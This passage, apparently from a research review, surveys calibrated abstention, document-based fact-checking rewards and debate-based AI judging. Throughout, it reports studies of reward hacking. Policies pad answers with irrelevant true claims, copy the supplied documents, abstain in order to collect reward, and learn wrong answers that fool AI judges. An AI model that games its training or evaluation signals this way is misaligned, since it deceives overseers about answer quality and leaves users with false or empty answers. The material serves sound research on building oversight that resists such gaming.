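Stating the threshold in the question helps only if the model compares it with its own chance of being right. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, the four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds. Moon tested four much smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training, and found that abstentions in these 12 checkpoints mostly depended on something other than this comparison.

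At a threshold of 75%, these checkpoints abstained on an average of 20% of 500 factual questions. Abstention rose to 91% when Moon added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, so the checkpoints answered slightly more often when errors were penalized more heavily.

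Four other open models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the same added line. They had plenty of room to abstain more, but their rates rose by 3.4 points at most, so the tiny change with the added line may not be explained only by abstention already being near its maximum. The checkpoints also declined many questions they could have answered. Moon built a filter outside the model that used the model's assessment of each answer, corrected with labelled examples. At a threshold of 50%, the filter let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. With the added line, the checkpoints answered only 7%.

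The checkpoints also largely ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to judge their own accuracy. In another test, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Fine-tuning one of the models on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90% didn't fix this. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% but 31% at the stricter 50%. At 75% and 90%, it abstained on all 300 questions in a sample from SimpleQA Verified. But on the main question set, asking for a reply of a few words raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. It had apparently learned to abstain when the prompt took a particular form.

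*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports better control and traces earlier failures to the way GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain. The wrong answers receive a reward of −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. After the division, the wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

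He and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Penalties near a threshold of 100% then become large enough to destabilise training, so the researchers gradually scale down all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions with thresholds between 0 and 90%. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% raised abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, changing the threshold no longer had a visible effect.

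This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, but it doesn't respond fully. At a 90% threshold, at least 90% of its answers should have been right, but only 81% were. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, and the model scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Average rates also can't show whether a small change in wording would undo the training, as it did for Moon.

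A separate component can decide whether to answer instead. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning with stated thresholds brought no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions. A second model, trained to predict whether an answer was right, did better on the trivia questions it was built for. Compared with a simple confidence filter, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a different question set, it scored lower than always abstaining would have. Moon's filter had the same weakness when its labelled examples came from another dataset, so both methods need labelled answers to questions like the ones people will ask.

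### When a judge supplies the label

All of these rules need a label *y* that records whether the answer is right. Answer keys and checkers provide it for some questions. For the rest, including most long answers, the label is usually a judge's verdict, so the rules reward the model for predicting that verdict.

The judge accepts an answer with probability *a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the approval rate from earlier, where *s* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge's verdict replaces *y*, the average Brier penalty is (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), which is lowest when *q* = *a*. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, the best report is 0.60, and a model that reports 0.50, the true chance that its answer is right, loses reward on average.

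Abstention thresholds shift too. Answering now pays when *a* is greater than *t*, which means when *p* is greater than (*t* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For the same judge, this gives:

| Threshold the developer sets | Chance of being right at which answering starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 30% | Any chance, even 0% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 87.5% |
| 90% | None, so the model should always abstain |

If the threshold is below *f*, every guess is worthwhile, because the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers. The judge also accepts only 80% of right answers, so with a threshold above *s*, answering isn't worthwhile even when the model is certain. The +1, 0, −1 reward is intended to set a threshold of 50%, but with this judge it would encourage answers with up to a 75% chance of being wrong.

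More convincing wrong answers again raise the policy's score with no gain in accuracy. If they raise *f* to 65%, the average score under Damani and colleagues' reward rises from 0.36 to 0.53, and the stated confidence that maximizes it rises to 72.5%.

Kalai and colleagues note that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. Wei and colleagues regraded their CRAG results with three different AI judges, and the trained model's error rate stayed between 18% and 20%. The model therefore probably hadn't just learned one judge's quirks, but regrading can't reveal mistakes that all three judges share.

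Converting the reported 0.60 back to 0.50 would require current values of *s* and *f*, which would have to be estimated from new answers with trustworthy labels. Testing calibration with the same judge would not reveal the problem, because the judge would accept 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence. The model would look perfectly calibrated even though half of those answers were false.

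## Checking claims against documents

A single label suits a long answer badly. A biography of 150 words can contain 35 separate facts, some right and some wrong. Automated fact-checking labels each fact separately and takes the label from documents, so the verdict depends less on how convincing the whole answer sounds. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each make sense alone.
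2. A search engine retrieves passages about each claim.
3. Another model reads each claim alongside its passages and marks it as supported or not.
4. A formula combines the marks into one score.

Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. The splitting step might produce four claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won the chemistry prize, and that she won it in 1910. Documents support all but the last, so the answer's precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 75%.

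### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied this method to biographies, because facts about people's lives are specific and rarely disputed. Annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Precision was 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT and 71% for Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers then automated the process, and their best automatic checker for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

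SAFE, published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check claims on other subjects. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still tried to check everything, including opinions and statements such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It also reads the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "he" with a name. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

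### Where each step goes wrong

The splitting step can divide a text too finely or too coarsely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) compared several splitters on the same texts. FActScore's produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, VeriScore's 8.3 and a third method's 1.7. The resulting verdicts scored between 66 and 72 out of 100. The best score came from a splitter that the researchers trained for the purpose, which produced 8.1 claims per text.

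Some sentences lose their point when they are split. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation, but neither result shows that the win strengthened it. Claims about causes and influence often have this form.

Retrieval often finds nothing decisive. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims written by language models against up to ten search results each, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore marks both unsettled and contradicted claims as unsupported, so a low score may only mean that the search failed. Scores also depend on the source. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rechecked biography claims against Wikipedia instead of the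 web, and precision fell by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported.

The verifying model also makes mistakes. In FActScore, ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims, while VeriScore seems to err mostly by rejecting supported ones. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, their labels confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

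Averaging the marks can hide such mistakes. In Min and colleagues' tests, marking InstructGPT's claims at random gave a score 7.5 points away from the human score, while one checker that used retrieval was 14.1 points off. Random marking came closer only because the human score was near 50%. Hidden mistakes matter more for a reward than for a benchmark, because a reward has to rank individual answers to the same question. The average also gives a trivial claim as much weight as a central one, and a model can raise its score by saying less.

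Evaluators usually correct for short answers by combining precision with a measure of recall. SAFE and VeriScore give an answer full recall if it contains at least *K* supported claims, where *K* is a typical number for the models being compared. But *K* changes with the set of models, and Amatya and colleagues found that this alone could move the combined score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

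Checking claims against documents costs much less than hiring experts. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. VeriScore, run on commercial models, cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. At that price, grading the 248,000 answers in the earlier example of a training run would cost about $640,000, compared with $18.6 million for the experts. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the same work for less.

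### When the metric becomes a reward

Goodhart's law applies to these metrics too once a policy trains on them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward around the loopholes they expected. If an answer contains *T* claims and the checker supports *S* of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

where *J* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

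The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer has no claims. Precision alone may encourage short answers, since stating one correct fact is much easier than stating 50 without a mistake. The second term therefore rewards detail, with diminishing returns. But a model could score well on both terms by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality.

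The researchers had seen a milder version of this trick in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The precision term alone can reward this kind of padding. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds 10 true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86. An extra claim raises the expected score if the checker's chance of supporting it exceeds the current score. At 0.73, adding a platitude with a 99% chance of support therefore raises the expected score, while adding a relevant fact with a 60% chance lowers it.

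The relevance term may be too small to prevent this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1. Even if the judge preferred the shorter answer and rejected the padded one, the shorter answer would score at most 0.83 and the padded one 0.86.

Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show the effect of each term. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

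| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best factuality scores but the worst answers, because the model padded its answers with general statements. When the reward included a relevance term, GPT-4o preferred the trained model slightly more often than not. The main model's reward uses precision and relevance and gives detail no weight.

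The relevance term, however, is an approval reward, since it rewards answers that an AI judge prefers. The document check limits what the policy can gain by persuading the judge, but it doesn't remove the need for one. GPT-4o was not the judge used in training, so the result isn't just a quirk of the training judge. The researchers considered human checking too expensive, so no people checked the answers.

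The original VeriScore was also too slow to use during training, taking about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, using 32 high-end graphics chips for the checking alone. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid retrieval during training. They check the starting model's claims in advance, turn the supported ones into a checklist for each question, and train a small model to predict the checker's verdict on other claims. The checklist also rewards answers that cover more facts, but only facts that the starting model had already produced.

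### All-or-nothing rewards

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Every acceptable answer gets the same reward, so padding doesn't increase it. The verifier reads the whole answer at once, which avoids errors from splitting it into claims. It also handles two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward does in the same time.

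In the main experiment, with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, this reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a VeriScore reward.

This reward doesn't penalize false claims that the retrieved pages don't address, so an invented detail about an obscure person gets full marks if no page mentions it. Song and colleagues' figures suggest that this gap could be large, since search results contradicted very few claims but neither supported nor contradicted many others. "I don't know" also gets full marks on every question. A penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the policy from always abstaining, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

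A stricter version requires support for every sentence. It closes the gap but gives the policy a stronger reason to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models this way:

| Model | Answers with every sentence supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.4% → 41.2% | 16.0 → 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6% → 51.2% | 19.4 → 8.6 |

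Even a model that could answer every question accurately would have this incentive if the checker made mistakes. Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others. A completely true answer with 16 claims then earns the reward 44% of the time, and one with three earns it 86% of the time.

Wang and colleagues added a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. Rewarding only checklist coverage led Qwen3-4B to write 36 claims per answer, but every claim was supported in only 9.7% of its answers. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and an AI judge's preference led it to write 24.9 claims per answer, with every claim supported in 27.3% of answers. Both of these last two figures are better than the untrained model's.

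Policies can exploit document checks in other ways. If the documents are in the prompt, the safest answer is to copy them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies learn to copy under such rewards and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. A policy can also dilute its false claims by repeating a safe one in different words. The medical model *Baichuan-M3* (2026) counters this by grouping claims with the same meaning before calculating the penalty for errors.

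A citation is weak evidence that a sentence is right, so rewarding citations would be simpler than checking claims against documents but less reliable. In Min and colleagues' study, Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Five methods on one model

These results are hard to compare because each team used its own models, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from answers that a fact-checker has scored in advance. A third is Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers and give some credit for abstaining.

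The researchers first tried to repeat each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality, for example, but not its reported result that helpfulness did not decline. KnowRL's published model raised reported accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that figure excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the questions. Correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

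They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave the models the same tests. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and VeriScore's results on 490 biographies.

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
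| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

With two exceptions, no method was significantly better than the untrained model on these two tests, on SimpleQA or on a set of general factual requests. Both exceptions were on biographies, after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.325 to 0.342. FAITH's precision also rose significantly, but only because its answers had shrunk to a word or so and contained 0.4 supported claims on average.

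For every model that wrote long answers, removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These losses are probably overestimates, because annotators in the human audit agreed that only 55% of the claims the automatic filter removed were irrelevant.

Amatya and colleagues found filler, meaning supported claims that don't address the question, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In one reply, the model said it knew nothing about a garden designer, then described what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 on the precision term. The reward rises with the amount of filler, but the 36% doesn't show that the reward caused the filler. The other methods that produced long answers had filler in 36% to 46% of their biographies, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own comparison of reward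 terms is better evidence that a policy learns to pad its answers.

The reproduction is also a weak test of what these methods could achieve with full training. The FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and the researchers had predicted that such a short run would produce much less than the published gain. For every method, they trained a small add-on to the model (a rank-32 adapter) instead of all the model's weights. They ran each method once, on one small model, and had to replace parts that the original teams had not released.

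They wrote to all five teams, but only FAITH's had replied by publication. That team supplied data for a final retrieval step that the reproduction had left out, and confirmed that the step's settings were lost. In the original paper, the full system gained about ten points on average, while the version without that step gained 1.2 points.

Another reproduction was more favourable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a VeriScore reward and with Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward. The table gives VeriScore's combined score for precision and recall, averaged over five sets of questions.

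| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The gain of more than six points on Llama suggests such rewards can work on a model of the size Amatya's team used, but the results for the two smaller Qwen models suggest the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Luo and colleagues raised Llama's score further, to 71.8, by using VeriScore to label steps in the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then training the model to imitate answers built on the reliable steps. Because VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final score, the improvement may partly come from matching VeriScore's ratings rather than from being more truthful.

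### Support and truth

Even a perfect checker of this kind would only establish whether documents support a claim. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, keep support and correctness apart in a study of heart diagnoses:

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the reasoning | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| Evidence contradicts the reasoning | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

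Before training, 26.0% of the diagnoses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were lucky guesses (correct but unsupported by the evidence), and 24.9% were evidence-based. A reward for support alone would have penalised the lucky guesses and favoured grounded errors, which are supported but wrong. Tamo and colleagues therefore rewarded both correctness and support, and the share of evidence-based diagnoses from the small Llama-3.2-3B rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. They could check correctness only because the hospital records contained the diagnosis. Without a known answer, a reward function can't distinguish an evidence-based answer from a grounded error.

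Sources can be wrong. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the text of a Wikipedia article said a film had won several awards for a debut director, while a table listed only one. Perplexity repeated the mistaken version. FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, and Min and colleagues warn against using it where sources often conflict or the facts are open to debate.

Documents also go out of date. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved time by collecting up to ten web pages for each question before training began. If a country elected a new president after that, a policy that named the right person would contradict the stored pages and receive no reward. Searching again during training would help, but it would take longer.

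New discoveries are harder to check this way, because at first no independent document supports them. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, a search would have found pages that described many of the problems as unsolved. A proof checker could have accepted a new theorem that day if someone had written its proof in Lean. VeriScore would probably have marked the theorem as unsupported, just as it would a made-up claim. The all-or-nothing reward could have rejected the theorem because old pages contradicted it, yet accepted a made-up claim that no page mentioned.

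## Debate and critique as aids to the judge

Many questions have neither an answer key nor a document that settles them. For these, developers often use an AI judge, which can assess even an argument that no web page mentions. But the policy can learn which false answers the judge accepts. One proposed remedy is for another model to look for flaws in the answer before the judge decides.

### How a policy learns its judge's errors

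Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. An AI judge read each problem and solution without seeing the reference answer. The reward rose with the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. Wang used the reference answers only to measure accuracy on 200 new problems.

| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
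|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

These are four of the 12 pairings Wang tried. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of the 12, but the judge accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it had been capable of improving. The 0.5B policy hardly improved even with that reward, but its accuracy stayed at about 32%, whereas it fell below 10% with two of the AI judges.

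The accepted mistakes were often ordinary ones in fluent solutions. In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Training reinforces a mistake the judge accepts as much as a correct answer, and the mistake may be easier to learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that gains in reward from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than gains from an answer key. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps only with the problems that need it.

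Most of Wang's judges were larger than the policies they judged, so a policy can exploit its judge without being the stronger model. Better judges were harder to exploit, however. By the end of training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted about half of wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. A judge weaker than the policy also often can't solve the problem itself, so it has nothing to compare the answer with. Developers will face this situation whenever they use an existing model to train a more capable one.

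A judge that reasons before it decides can still be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, on tasks without answer keys, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial answers. These answers scored well with a stronger judge that the researchers treated as the gold standard. They also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark with AI judges, and even a judge as strong as GPT-4.1 was vulnerable to them.

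In a blog post that shares its title with the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training process prevents it. They suggest that an opponent that improves along with the policy could do this.

### The debate game

The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two agents each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. After training, developers can drop the debate and use only the opening answer.

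Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent that opens with a false answer will usually lose, and training will favour true answers. They say that experiments have to test the claim in each setting.

The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every feature of the two places. The debate follows just one of many possible lines of argument, but if both agents argue well, its outcome is evidence about how the others would have gone.

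Debate can save a judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks her for the counts in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this about 20 times, until they are disputing whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and that one number, instead of a million numbers.

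Irving and colleagues make the saving precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge that can only do calculations of manageable length, meaning that the time they take grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. If the judge checks a single answer to question *q*, it can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* that passes the check?", which is the class known as NP. In a debate, the question becomes

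$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\;\cdots\;H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on each turn until the judge accepts her case. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a board game of limited length.

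Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real models don't have unlimited computing power and don't play perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the last question. If the judge does err, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards a point the judge tends to get wrong.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the agents argued by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment is good evidence that agents with opposed rewards can pick out useful facts for a judge. But the agents couldn't lie about a pixel, so it shows little about how well debate works when the judge has to assess an argument.

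### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Splitting a claim into smaller ones works only if the honest debater can tell which part is false. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the false subclaim. If he can challenge only one and has to guess, Alice wins 99% of the time, even if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

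One response is to make the debaters write out an argument that a person could check in full. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed step and ignore the rest, which was the main attraction of the original game.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but change what Bob has to do:

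1. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the next topic, and the process repeats until the judge can settle the question directly.

In the example, Bob can give every subclaim a probability of 99%. These estimates are right on average, and since Alice can't find the flaw, she can't identify one that is reliably wrong. But a 1% doubt about each of 100 subclaims adds up to enough for her conclusion to be false, so she hasn't established it, and Bob can now win without finding the flaw.

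Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this game can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing than the prover does. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. In their example, a programmer defends code with many overlapping tests, so doubts about any single test don't overturn the conclusion.

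A long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential can fail this requirement even if it is correct. If the chain has 100 steps, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% might overturn the conclusion, and the judge could not then tell it from the dishonest case. The protocol rejects such arguments, which reduces false acceptances but also excludes some true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people's judgments are imprecise, so an argument that depends on many of them being exactly right deserves suspicion. Their original proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the team later found and corrected.

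The proof also identifies the best strategies without showing that training will find them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the protocol on reading-comprehension questions with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using stronger models in place of the human judge. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they don't think the small scale fully explains the failure. But even before training, their estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

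Prover-verifier games aim only to train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that these games optimise for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readable reasoning still helps if the judge checks it, but Elasky and colleagues' experiments show that some judges don't.

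### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge when no one has trained either side to win. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the strong model argues for its own answer and no critic replies.

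They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
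| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge wrongly rejected about as many right answers as before, so it had not just become harsher. Reducing false acceptances is the more useful kind of improvement for a reward function, because a false acceptance trains the policy to repeat a mistake.

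Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at telling right from wrong answers, and the judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critique to summarise.

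All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems and correctly assessing 76–91% of the answers. This advantage is the usual argument for critique, but it did not predict where debate would help, since a critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still know nothing that the judge doesn't.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Giving the judge a second, independent advocate for an answer did not produce the same benefit on the programming tasks, so the gain came from the critique and not simply from extra computation. A developer who only wants better labels could use one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

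Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions failed together, nobody can tell which mattered more. General ability may also explain the split. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics task, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. This minimum isn't the ability to solve the problem, since Gemini 3 Flash benefited despite solving only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while gpt-oss-20b solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't.

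### Training against a critic

An early improvement in the judge's verdicts may not last through training, since the policy and the critic will both learn what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and solved about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

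The policy played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and then a critique of it as Bob. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly, as in RLVR.

The policy's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when trained with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the answer key, or about 45%. The gain is modest, and the comparison uses three runs without the critic, four with it and one with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but concede that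 this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

The results after accuracy peaked matter more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with an answer key can measure accuracy and stop training at the best point, but one who needs an AI judge can't. A method that keeps accuracy steady is much safer for that developer.

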